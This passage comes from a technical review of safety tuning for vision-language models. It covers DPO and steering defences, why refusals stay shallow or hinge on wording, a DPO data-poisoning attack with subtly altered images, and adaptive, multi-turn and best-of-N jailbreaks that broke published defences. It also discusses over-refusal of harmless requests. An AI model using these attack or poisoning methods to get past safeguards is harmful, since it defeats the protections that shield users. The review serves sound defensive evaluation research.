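The abstract's claim that SPO-VLM does not compromise visual understanding holds for Qwen2-VL, but not for LLaVA, whose MM-Vet score fell by 29%, or MiniGPT-4, whose MME score fell by 21%. SPO-VLM still preserves more visual understanding than ASTRA in most of the tests.

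Steering, the first stage, produced most of the reduction in successful jailbreaks. On Qwen2-VL, it reduced the AdvBench ASR from 75.0% to 11.0%, and preference training, the second stage, reduced it further to 6.4%. Preference training accounted for a larger share of the reduction in toxic language, where the average score fell from 30.7 to 21.0 after steering and to 11.5 after preference training. This makes sense because preference training rewards low toxicity directly.

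Wu and colleagues built the first-stage vectors from RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench and Anthropic's harmful prompts, and tested the models on the same three collections. Their test on MM-SafetyBench is therefore better evidence that the protection generalises. On that benchmark, SPO-VLM had a lower ASR than both the original model and ASTRA for all three VLMs.

Steering is easy to add to a model, which suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the steering by leaving the vector out.

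## Why does preference tuning help, and why does it leave gaps?

Plain DPO brought LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers close to zero on fixed tests, but an attacker with the model's weights could still get harmful answers to a third of requests. The training loss explains part of both results. Unlike SFT, DPO directly penalises harmful answers, but only on its training examples, and the penalty nearly disappears once the model ranks those correctly. The model can also learn shortcuts that lower the loss without making it better at recognising harm.

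### What a rejected answer adds

SFT on refusals makes refusals more likely and all other text less likely as a side effect. A simplified calculation shows how little of that effect reaches the harmful answer. Treat each whole answer $i$ as a single option with a score $z_i$ and a probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, gives the harmful answer from the training data 1% of the time, and writes something else the other 9%. The table shows how the gradient pushes each score in one step of SFT and in the first step of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. The useful comparison is between values in the same column, because developers use different learning rates for the two methods.

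| Answer | Probability | SFT push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Harmful answer in the data | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes the harmful answer down in proportion to its probability, so the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Most of the downward push falls on other text, much of which may be harmless. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pushes the harmful answer down as hard as it pushes the refusal up, even when the harmful answer is already unlikely.

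DPO does not directly lower the scores of answers outside the pair, some of which are also harmful. However, all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the score of one harmful answer usually lowers the scores of similar ones. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got better results with answers from twelve different models than with answers from a few similar models.

The comparison by Weng and colleagues fits this account, since their optimised images worked much less often on LLaVA-1.5 after plain DPO than after SFT. But DPO's longer training may explain part of that difference.

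### Average loss and the worst case

SFT and DPO both minimise the average loss over the training data, while a defender cares about the worst input an attacker can produce. A low average limits how often the model fails on ordinary inputs. The DPO loss is never negative, so if it averages 0.01, at most 1.4% of inputs from the same source can have a loss above 0.69, its value at the start of training. But an optimised image does not come from that source, and the training data may contain nothing like it, in which case a low average does not limit the loss on that image.

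An attack can also overturn a refusal that looks secure. The log-odds of refusal are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that the model refuses. The table shows the effect on four models of an attack that lowers their log-odds by 5, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Refusal rate without attack | Log-odds | Refusal rate under attack | Harmful answers to 200 requests, without and with attack |
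|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 6% | 20 and 189 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 40% | 2 and 120 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 87% | 0.2 and 26 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 98.5% | 0.02 and 3 |

An ordinary test with 200 requests would usually find no harmful answers from either of the last two models, yet one of them would comply about nine times as often as the other under the attack. DPO does little to widen the model's safety margin because its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Adversary-aware DPO helps by adding attacked images to the training data, so they count towards the average loss.

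The gap between average and worst-case performance explains why weaknesses can remain after tuning, but not where to look for them. Researchers have proposed four more specific causes, each with some experimental support, but none of the main experiments measured refusals in a VLM tuned with DPO.

### Neglecting the picture

If the wording of two answers usually reveals which is better, a model can lower the DPO loss without using the picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *mDPO* by training Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs about pictures, once with the pictures and once without them. The version trained without pictures did as well as the other or slightly better on MMHalBench, a hallucination test.

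Their repair adds pairs in which only the picture differs. The question and the preferred answer stay the same, and the rejected picture is a small random crop that no longer supports the answer. If $\Delta(y, m)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model when the picture is $m$, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w, m_w) - \Delta(y_w, m_l)]\big)$$

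where $m_w$ is the full picture and $m_l$ is the crop. The model can't lower this loss using the text alone, because the text is identical on both sides.

Wang and colleagues also saw that preferred answers often became less likely during DPO, which the ordinary loss allows as long as rejected answers fall further. They added another term, the anchor, that penalises the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. For Bunny, the results on MMHalBench were:

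| Training | Score out of 6 | Answers with hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 |
| DPO and picture pairs | 2.50 | 48 |
| DPO, anchor and picture pairs | 2.96 | 42 |

The largest gain came on questions that assume something false about the picture. The score on these was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after the full method, although both scores appear to be averages over only 12 questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain DPO raised the share of answers with hallucinations from 57% to 65%, while the full method lowered it to 54%.

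The experiment tested DPO on VLMs directly, but it measured hallucination. A model that neglects the picture could still refuse any request whose text is openly harmful, and it should fail mainly when the harm is in the picture, as in FigStep. The results on SPA-VL are evidence that DPO-trained models don't ignore pictures completely, since DPO there nearly eliminated harmful answers to phrases drawn as images. A model that ignored pictures completely could have done this only by refusing requests whose text looked harmless.

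A weaker version is still plausible. Ji and colleagues found that the pictures in SPA-VL's harmful requests made little difference to Qwen2-VL, so for this model most of the harm was already in the text. Tuning on SPA-VL with the pictures removed would show how much of the safety gain depends on them.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

The DPO loss depends on the total change in an answer's log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. A harmful answer's log-probability can fall by 30 because the first three tokens each drop by 10 or because 300 tokens each drop by 0.1, and the loss is the same in both cases. But if only the first three tokens changed, an attacker who gets the model past them faces almost the same model as before tuning.

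Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in two text models, the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. They first tested the base models, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of requests. When they made every answer begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. Changing a few opening words was therefore enough to make an untuned model look fairly safe.

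Researchers compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most on the first few tokens and much less later. In a prefilling attack, which starts the model's answer for it, five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 Chat to 42%, and 40 tokens raised it to 57%.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in both kinds of training. People writing SFT examples don't include answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. RLHF scores the model on its own answers, so once the model consistently opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that the reward model could penalise.

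They supplied the missing examples by training Llama 2 Chat on 256 harmful requests, teaching it to refuse even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They included ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. They used SFT, not preference tuning. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
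| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Usefulness hardly changed, with the win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prefilling attacks succeeded much less often, which is unsurprising because the training examples closely resembled them. GCG and varied sampling also succeeded less often, which is better evidence that shallow training was a cause of the vulnerability. But GCG still worked almost one time in five, so shallow training was probably not the only cause.

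A separate experiment supports the same explanation. Fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when the loss mainly kept the first five tokens of each answer from changing. Protecting five tokens should have helped much less if the model's safety had been spread evenly through its answers.

DPO might do better than RLHF here, because it trains the model against complete harmful answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly standard DPO suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Averaged over three models, the suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3, so it extended past the opening. A version of DPO that introduced the training data in stages raised this to 9.0 and made the models more resistant to prefilling. The depth of safety training therefore depends on how the developer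 runs DPO as well as on the loss.

Models may also detect harm deep in an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a text model's answer. The model's internal vectors at that marker separated harmful from harmless content well, and did so better as the answer got longer. The vectors at ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal. A developer could use the signal at the marker to stop a harmful answer after it has started.

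Qi and colleagues tested only text models. Their explanation probably applies to VLMs too, because the same kind of language model writes the answer, and many image attacks optimise the picture only to produce a compliant opening. A prefilling test on a VLM before and after DPO would show whether the tuning improved safety beyond the opening of the answer.

### Pictures that make a request look safer

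A language model's internal vectors can clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but adding a picture can blur the difference. Zou, Kang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025). They prepared each request in two forms with roughly the same meaning, one with a picture and one with a caption in its place.

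They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It was right about 90% of the time on requests with captions, but a probe trained and tested on requests with pictures was right only about 65% of the time. When they trained the probe on captions and tested it on pictures, it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones as safe, so most of its errors were harmful requests labelled as safe.

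To measure the effect, Zou and colleagues defined a safety direction, the average vector for harmless text requests minus the average for harmful ones. They then measured how the vectors shift when a picture replaces its caption. The cosine similarity between the average shift and the safety direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was above 0.7 for harmful requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for those that did not. Even a blank picture moved the vectors somewhat in the safety direction.

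This is a correlation, and the researchers formed the groups by whether the attack had worked. Their repair, ShiftDC, is a stronger test because it changes the vectors directly. It removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction and leaves the rest:

$$\hat{a} = a - \frac{m \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

Here $a$ is the original internal vector and $\hat{a}$ is the corrected one. The method needs no training, but the model has to caption the picture and process the captioned request before it answers.

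On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench's combined pictures, it reduced the overall rate from 70.5% to 43.6%, but that rate includes the five scenarios about politics, law, finance and health, where ordinary answers can count as successful attacks. Averaged over the eight openly harmful scenarios, the rate fell from 53% to 10%. The model's MM-Vet score hardly changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

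These results support the idea that the shift causes some of the failures. But 10% is well below the 22% the untreated model scored on the same eight scenarios as text only, and a method that only undid the picture's effect should have ended up near 22%. The captions may have made the harm more explicit than the original text did. The judge also checked only for refusal phrases, which is an unreliable way to recognise harmful answers.

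Zou and colleagues did not test a VLM that had been preference-tuned for safety, so their results explain why a VLM might need such tuning but not why the tuning leaves gaps. Preference tuning could remove the shift, or it could teach the model to refuse despite it. Weng and colleagues found that attacked requests stayed closer to the harmful group after adversary-aware training, but they did not plot results for plain DPO. Running the probe on a VLM before and after DPO would help distinguish these possibilities.

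The safety direction may also help explain over-refusal. Zou and colleagues examined an existing defence that adds a written warning to each request. The warning moved the vectors for both harmful and harmless requests towards the unsafe side, which would make the model refuse more of both. ShiftDC hardly changed how often the models misclassified harmless requests as unsafe.

### Refusals triggered by superficial words

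A model can learn to refuse certain phrasings instead of harmful requests. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied this in VLGuard, a dataset for supervised safety fine-tuning. More than 80% of the dataset's harmless questions began with the same question word, and the word "share" appeared only in harmful ones. A model trained on this data can do well by relying almost entirely on these words.

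To test for this, the researchers reworded harmful requests to begin with the common question word without changing their meaning. They allowed three rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They also added "share" to the beginning of harmless requests. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Training | ASR, original | ASR, reworded | Harmless requests refused, original | Harmless requests refused, reworded |
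|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safety SFT | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

Safety SFT looked almost perfect on the original requests, but a superficial change undid much of its effect and made the model refuse most harmless requests. Allowing three tries explains part of the increase in attack success, but the rate was still 25% with one try. Rewordings that did not begin with the common question word had little effect, and hiding that word from the model made refusals much more likely.

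Their repair drops the examples of good refusals and uses unlearning, which trains a model to lose a capability or some knowledge. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the half of the DPO loss that pushes probability down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

In these experiments, however, Chen and colleagues applied NPO to the harmful questions without any answers, so the results don't show what rejected answers contribute to DPO. The other method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful inputs towards random values.

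RMU has a low attack success rate, but on the original harmful requests the model refused only 5% of the time and wrote something irrelevant 94% of the time. This prevents harm, but the user doesn't learn why there is no useful answer. A simpler repair, which Chen and colleagues did not include in their comparison, would be to reword the training questions so that each opening word is equally common in harmful and harmless ones.

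The researchers also conclude that these word associations are a bigger weakness than optimised text, because a GCG suffix succeeded only 5.5% of the time on the model with safety SFT. But they optimised the suffix on the original LLaVA-1.5, and one optimised against the tuned model might have worked much better.

Most of this evidence concerns SFT. For preference tuning, Chen and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with PPO on SPA-VL. Beginning harmful requests with a word rare in the training data raised the attack success rate from about 12% to nearly 30% with one try, and to over 60% with more tries. Beginning harmless requests with a common question word raised refusals from 39% to 79%. They show only individual examples for DPO.

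The PPO result depends on a strict judge, which counted any answer related to a harmful request as unsafe unless it was a refusal. The PPO models tuned on SPA-VL often suggest harmless alternatives, which this judge could count as successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful answers from a similar PPO model on what appears to be the same set of 265 questions. The true attack success rate is therefore probably lower than 60%, but the sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests suggests that the model's refusals depended partly on wording.

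Preference pairs do not remove this problem. Each pair has two answers to the same question, but if refusals are usually preferred for questions that start with one word and full answers for questions that start with another, the first word still predicts which answer is preferred.

### Preference data chosen by an attacker

The gaps above can arise by accident from training data that no one has tampered with. An attacker who can add pairs to the data may also create a gap deliberately, which is called data poisoning. An obvious method is to swap the labels so that the worse answer counts as better, but a person checking the data could notice. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attack that makes slight changes only to the pictures and keeps the questions, answers and labels correct.

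In one test, the poisoned pairs contain pictures of blue cars and a question about the colour, with "blue" marked as a better answer than "red". After DPO on these and many ordinary pairs, the model calls red cars blue. The attacker does not need to alter any pictures once the model is in use.

The attacker's target is a preference margin, averaged over $M$ example pictures such as photographs of red cars:

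$$T(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[s_\theta\big(y_i^{\text{correct}}\big) - s_\theta\big(y_i^{\text{wrong}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is an answer's log-probability divided by its length. A margin below zero means the model now tends to prefer the wrong answer. The attacker wants training to lower $T$, but repeating the developer's whole training run for every possible change to a picture would take far too much computation.

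Jian and Yang therefore estimate the effect of a single training step. They alter each picture so that learning from its pair changes the model's weights in a direction that also lowers $T$. They then score every altered pair by how much it should lower the margin and keep the highest-scoring ones. A selected pair still looks to a person like a correct lesson about a blue car.

The table gives the results on Qwen3-VL-2B as the percentage of unaltered target pictures on which the model gave the attacker's wrong answer. About 250 poisoned pairs, equal to 2% of the 12,283 ordinary pairs, were enough for the politician and traffic-light tests, while the car test used about 610, or 5%.

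| Training data | One politician named as another | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned pairs | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pictures with random noise | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Altered pictures, chosen at random | 74.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
| Altered pictures, highest scores | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Swapped labels | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

Most of the attack's effect comes from the altered pictures, and choosing the best pairs adds six or seven percentage points. The attack was about as effective as swapping the labels, which is much easier to spot. A simpler method that made the altered pictures resemble the target pictures to the image encoder reached at most 12.5%. The attack therefore relies on how the pictures steer the DPO update, not just on making one object look like another.

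A developer could easily miss the damage. The poisoned models still answered 86% to 98% of ordinary questions about the untargeted class correctly, and their scores on two general tests barely changed. Even the best filter for unusual pictures did little better than chance, finding 13% of the poisoned pictures when it removed 10% of all pictures. Compressing the images largely stopped the car attack but was less reliable against the others.

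The attacker needs the weights of the developer's starting model and a way to contribute pairs to the training data, but does not need to control the training or change anyone else's data. This is realistic when a developer tunes an open model on data from outside contributors. The attacker may not even need those weights, since pictures altered for Qwen3-VL-2B also raised the rate of wrong answers on three other models by 12 to 59 percentage points.

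The attack has been shown only to cause wrong answers. Besides the tests in the table, Jian and Yang got Qwen3-VL-2B to present junk food as healthy 97% of the time, but they did not try to weaken its refusals. They used image-similarity scores and another model to measure how well the changes were hidden, so it is unclear how many a careful human reviewer would notice. Still, checking that each preferred answer is correct would not catch this attack, so developers would also need to know where their pictures came from.

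## How well does the resistance hold against attackers who adapt?

Adversary-aware DPO cut LLaVA-1.5's compliance under one optimised-image attack to 0.5%, but the attacks in that test resembled those used in training. A real attacker can study a defence and design a new attack around its weak points. Researchers who test defences this way have broken most of them, first in image classification and more recently in language models. The published tests of adversary-aware DPO and AdPO meet only some of the standards for this kind of testing, so a better attack could succeed more often than their results suggest.

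### Lessons from image classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model, which sets out what they can see and change. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven had obfuscated gradients, meaning that the classifier was still easy to fool but an attacker could no longer use its gradients to work out how. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

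PixelDefend cleans each picture with a second network before classifying it. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on attacked pictures and thought it was impractical to compute gradients through the cleaning step. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as usual but replaced it with a simple approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%.

A defence can also spoil gradients by accident. They list five warning signs, all of which involve extra power that fails to help the attacker:

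- One large gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the weights work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds successful changes that gradients miss.
- A much larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn of this problem in defences that add random noise inside a network.

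Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. A classifier trained against PGD kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims. This is encouraging for adversary-aware DPO and AdPO, which both use adversarial training. But adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of change used in training.

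By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they examined, using existing tools. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack designed for a different one. Others had optimised a loss that corresponded poorly to attack success, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed.

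Tramèr and colleagues also found that adversarial training with a weak attack produces a model that a stronger attack can break. The one-step version of adversary-aware DPO may have this weakness. It had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the PGD version on LLaVA-1.5, but only against the attacks that Weng and colleagues tried.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They tested two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email.

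For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes inputs and learns from their scores. In the search attack, a language model varies the best inputs found so far. The researchers also used a gradient-based attack on one defence and held a red-teaming competition with over 500 participants. They checked successful attacks by hand, because an optimiser can find inputs that an automatic judge wrongly counts as successes.

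| Defence | What it does | ASR of adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96 |
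| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs or outputs | over 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs or outputs | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76 |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether an input distracts the model from repeating a secret key. The attack got past this check and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

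A fixed test can greatly overstate a defence's resistance. Against MetaSecAlign, the standard attacks in one benchmark had a success rate of 2%, while the search attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. Knowing the defence helped the attacker against MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about MELON and 95% of the time when it had a full description.

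On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people were competing against one search method, but it shows that attacks can succeed more often than the automated search did.

These findings only partly apply to VLMs. Attackers can use the same methods on a VLM's text input, but they can also attack through the image, where gradients work far more reliably than on text. Nasr and colleagues recommend against relying on gradient attacks for text, so their results provide little evidence about how a strong image attack would perform.

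They also found that training on a fixed set of attacks is easy to defeat, and they distinguish it from training that creates new attacks against the current model at every step. The second kind has protected image classifiers against the sort of attack used in training. Adversary-aware DPO and AdPO both train this way, so their resistance to optimised images may hold even though the twelve text defences failed. That failure does cast doubt on adversary-aware DPO's resistance to typed jailbreaks, because its training never optimised text. The evidence for ordinary preference tuning on SPA-VL is weaker still, since its near-zero results all come from fixed attacks.

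### What an adaptive test of a tuned VLM needs

In a fair test, the attacker optimises new images against the tuned model's own weights and runs the same attack on the untuned model as a control. If the attack fails on the untuned model too, it is too weak to measure the effect of tuning.

The attacker should also try objectives the developer did not use. Adversary-aware DPO trains against images that make one known harmful answer more likely. An attacker could instead make the refusal less likely, aim for several openings to the answer, or push the model's internal vectors towards those of a harmless request that it answers. The last method resembles an attack that Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors of attacked images.

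Whatever objective the attacker optimises, a low loss must mean that the attack succeeded. If the model begins agreeably and then refuses, an attacker who optimises only the opening could reach a nearly perfect loss without getting a single harmful answer. The tester might then overestimate the model's resistance.

Different optimisers reveal different weaknesses. PGD works within a fixed budget, whereas the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works, by maximising

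$$L(x') - \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

where $L$ is high when the attack succeeds and $\lambda$ sets the price of changing the picture $x$ into $x'$. The attacker adjusts $\lambda$ until they find the smallest successful change. This would expose a model that resists everything at 4/255 but gives way at 5/255. When gradients are unreliable, methods that use only the model's outputs may do better than either.

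The tester should add attack steps and random restarts until they stop helping, and then allow larger image changes than those used in training. Unlimited changes must succeed against a classifier, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. They may not overcome a refusal, since a model that judged only the typed request would refuse whatever the picture showed. But Carlini and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on early VLMs with very large image changes, so a much lower rate on a tuned model would be a reason to check the attack.

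The attacker should also be free to change the image and the text together. A much weaker image attack may succeed if a reworded request has already brought the model close to complying.

Finally, the tester should count a request as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. With $n$ requests and a set of attacks $A$, this rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a \in A} s_{i,a}$$

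where $s_{i,a}$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. On LLaVA-1.5 after plain DPO, the universal image broke 24 of 200 requests and the separate images broke 66. An attacker who tried both would have broken between 66 and 90, which is 33% to 45%. The separate rates don't show where in this range the true figure lies.

### How the two defences measure up

The table compares the tests in the first version of each paper with these requirements.

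| Requirement | Adversary-aware DPO | AdPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attack uses the model's weights | Yes, with two methods | Yes |
| Objective differs from training | Partly, with the universal image | Yes, with correct captions and target sentences |
| Several optimisers | No, both attacks use PGD | Yes, APGD and two forms of C&W |
| Many steps | Number not given | 100 for untargeted attacks, 10,000 for targeted ones |
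| Larger budget than in training | Budget not given | Yes for the encoder trained at 2/255, but nothing above 4/255 |
| Image and text optimised together | No | Not in the main tests |

Unlike most earlier work on safety tuning, Weng and colleagues included white-box attacks. They also scored the answers with a classifier that looks for harmful content instead of stock refusals. They acknowledge that they used only PGD to create the training attacks and suggest trying other methods, such as C&W. But the first version of their paper doesn't give the test attacks' budget, steps or restarts. It also doesn't say whether they optimised new images for each tuned model or reused old ones, which would have tested only whether attacks transfer between models.

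One result on LLaVA-1.5 resembles a warning sign that an attack is missing images that would work. Before tuning, a separate image for each request worked better than one universal image. After tuning with the full method, the universal image worked on 10 of 200 requests and the separate images on only 1. An attacker who can choose a separate image for each request could use the universal image every time, so with equal budgets the separate attack should never do worse. At least nine requests therefore had a working image that the separate attack missed. A gap this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

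The tuned model's gradients may be a poor guide for the attack. Or the model may have learned to resist the separate attack in particular, because its training used a similar one, while the universal image was optimized for a different objective. The two attacks may also have had different budgets. Starting the separate attack from the universal image would be an easy way to test whether the 0.5% is too low.

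LLaVA-1.6 has a different weakness. After the full method was applied, neither image attack succeeded on more than one request in 200, but fixed typed jailbreaks paired with ordinary pictures still worked 8.4% of the time. An attacker with the weights could pair one of those jailbreaks with an optimised picture. Weng and colleagues tested the two kinds of attack only separately, and combining them could succeed considerably more often than 8.4% of the time.

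Liu and colleagues tested AdPO in more varied ways. They trained the encoder with ten-step PGD on its own features, but their test attacks worked through the whole VLM and were designed to make correct captions unlikely. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On VQAv2, accuracy was 32.4% under APGD, and the alternative optimisers did not lower it further, with 33.1% under C&W and 32.8% under a smoothed form of C&W.

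As expected, the captioning score of the encoder trained at 2/255 fell by about a third when the attack budget doubled to 4/255. This suggests that the gradients still gave the attack useful information.

None of the targeted attacks succeeded against AdPO, even though they ran for 10,000 steps each and are the most demanding part of the evaluation. However, an attack counted as successful only if the model's output contained the target sentence, so a false medical claim in slightly different words would have counted as a failure. Judging outputs by meaning could give a higher success rate.

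The untargeted attacks stopped at 100 steps. Liu and colleagues clearly could have run longer ones, and a plot of the captioning score after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether the score keeps falling after step 100. An attack with a pixel change above 4/255 would be just as informative, because a slightly visible pattern may not bother an attacker who is uploading their own picture. Liu and colleagues also report that AdPO helps prevent jailbreaks, but the main tests measure only whether a model describes pictures correctly.

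### Attacks that adapt during a conversation

Tests with one image and one request leave out attackers who respond to the model's answers. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, automated such an attack (MAPA). An attacker model plans a conversation that moves gradually towards the harmful request. At each turn, MAPA tries text alone, the same text with a generated picture, and a reworded text that relies on the picture for its meaning. It keeps the answer closest in meaning to the attacker's goal.

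MAPA then compares that answer with the one from the previous turn. If the conversation is getting closer to the goal, MAPA moves on. Otherwise it retries the turn or goes back one turn. After a failed conversation, the attacker model makes a new plan based on what went wrong, with up to three attempts per request.

On 60 HarmBench requests, MAPA succeeded far more often than Chain of Attack, an earlier text-only multi-turn method. Part of the gain came from MAPA sending more queries, so Choi and colleagues also let Chain of Attack repeat its attacks until it had sent about as many. The table gives success rates in per cent.

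| Model | Chain of Attack, standard run | Chain of Attack, similar number of queries | MAPA | MAPA's average queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 75.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.3 | 86.7 | 100 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 63.3 | 85.0 | 91.7 | 34 |

Repeating Chain of Attack, the older attack, closed much of the gap with MAPA, especially on Llama, where MAPA still leads by four requests out of 60. A tester who ran Chain of Attack only once would have thought that Llama resisted over a third of the requests. MAPA also succeeded on 88.3% of requests to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024.

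Pictures contributed less than the conversation. In a smaller test with 30 requests and three models, MAPA succeeded in 80 of 90 cases, and a version without pictures succeeded in 74. When the attacker had one attempt against Llama, text alone worked on 67% of requests, but text that relied on a picture worked on 20%. MAPA's advantage is that it can drop the picture when it doesn't help.

MAPA, a multi-turn attack, far outperformed two single-turn image attacks on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, but something may have gone wrong with the comparison. MAPA succeeded on 87% to 93% of requests across the three open models, while the single-turn attacks never succeeded on any of them. Yet one of those single-turn attacks had worked on 67% of HarmBench requests against the same LLaVA model.

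Extra safeguards reduced MAPA's success but did not stop it. A written safety instruction, AdaShield-Static, lowered the average success rate to 69.4%, and a separate filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, lowered it to 75.0%. Choi and colleagues report drops of 19 and 14 percentage points, but they appear to subtract from the average for 30 requests, while the new percentages are consistent with a test on 60. Compared with the 60-request average of 96.7%, the drops are about 27 and 22 points.

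None of these models was trained with adversary-aware DPO or AdPO. The experiment shows that a test of either method needs to include multi-turn attacks, but it did not measure how well the methods would resist them.

### Trying many variations

An attacker can also adapt very little and try many times. Hughes, Price and Lynch (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made random changes to a request, such as shuffling or capitalising its letters, until one version worked. With 10,000 altered text prompts per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also jailbroke VLMs by similarly varying image inputs, and found that the success rate kept rising with more attempts. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the method needs no access to weights and is easy to repeat on any VLM.

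Hughes and colleagues found that success followed roughly a power law over many orders of magnitude. A common explanation is that requests differ widely in difficulty. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, the share of requests that still resist after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^N$. When the density of requests with very small $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, this share shrinks as

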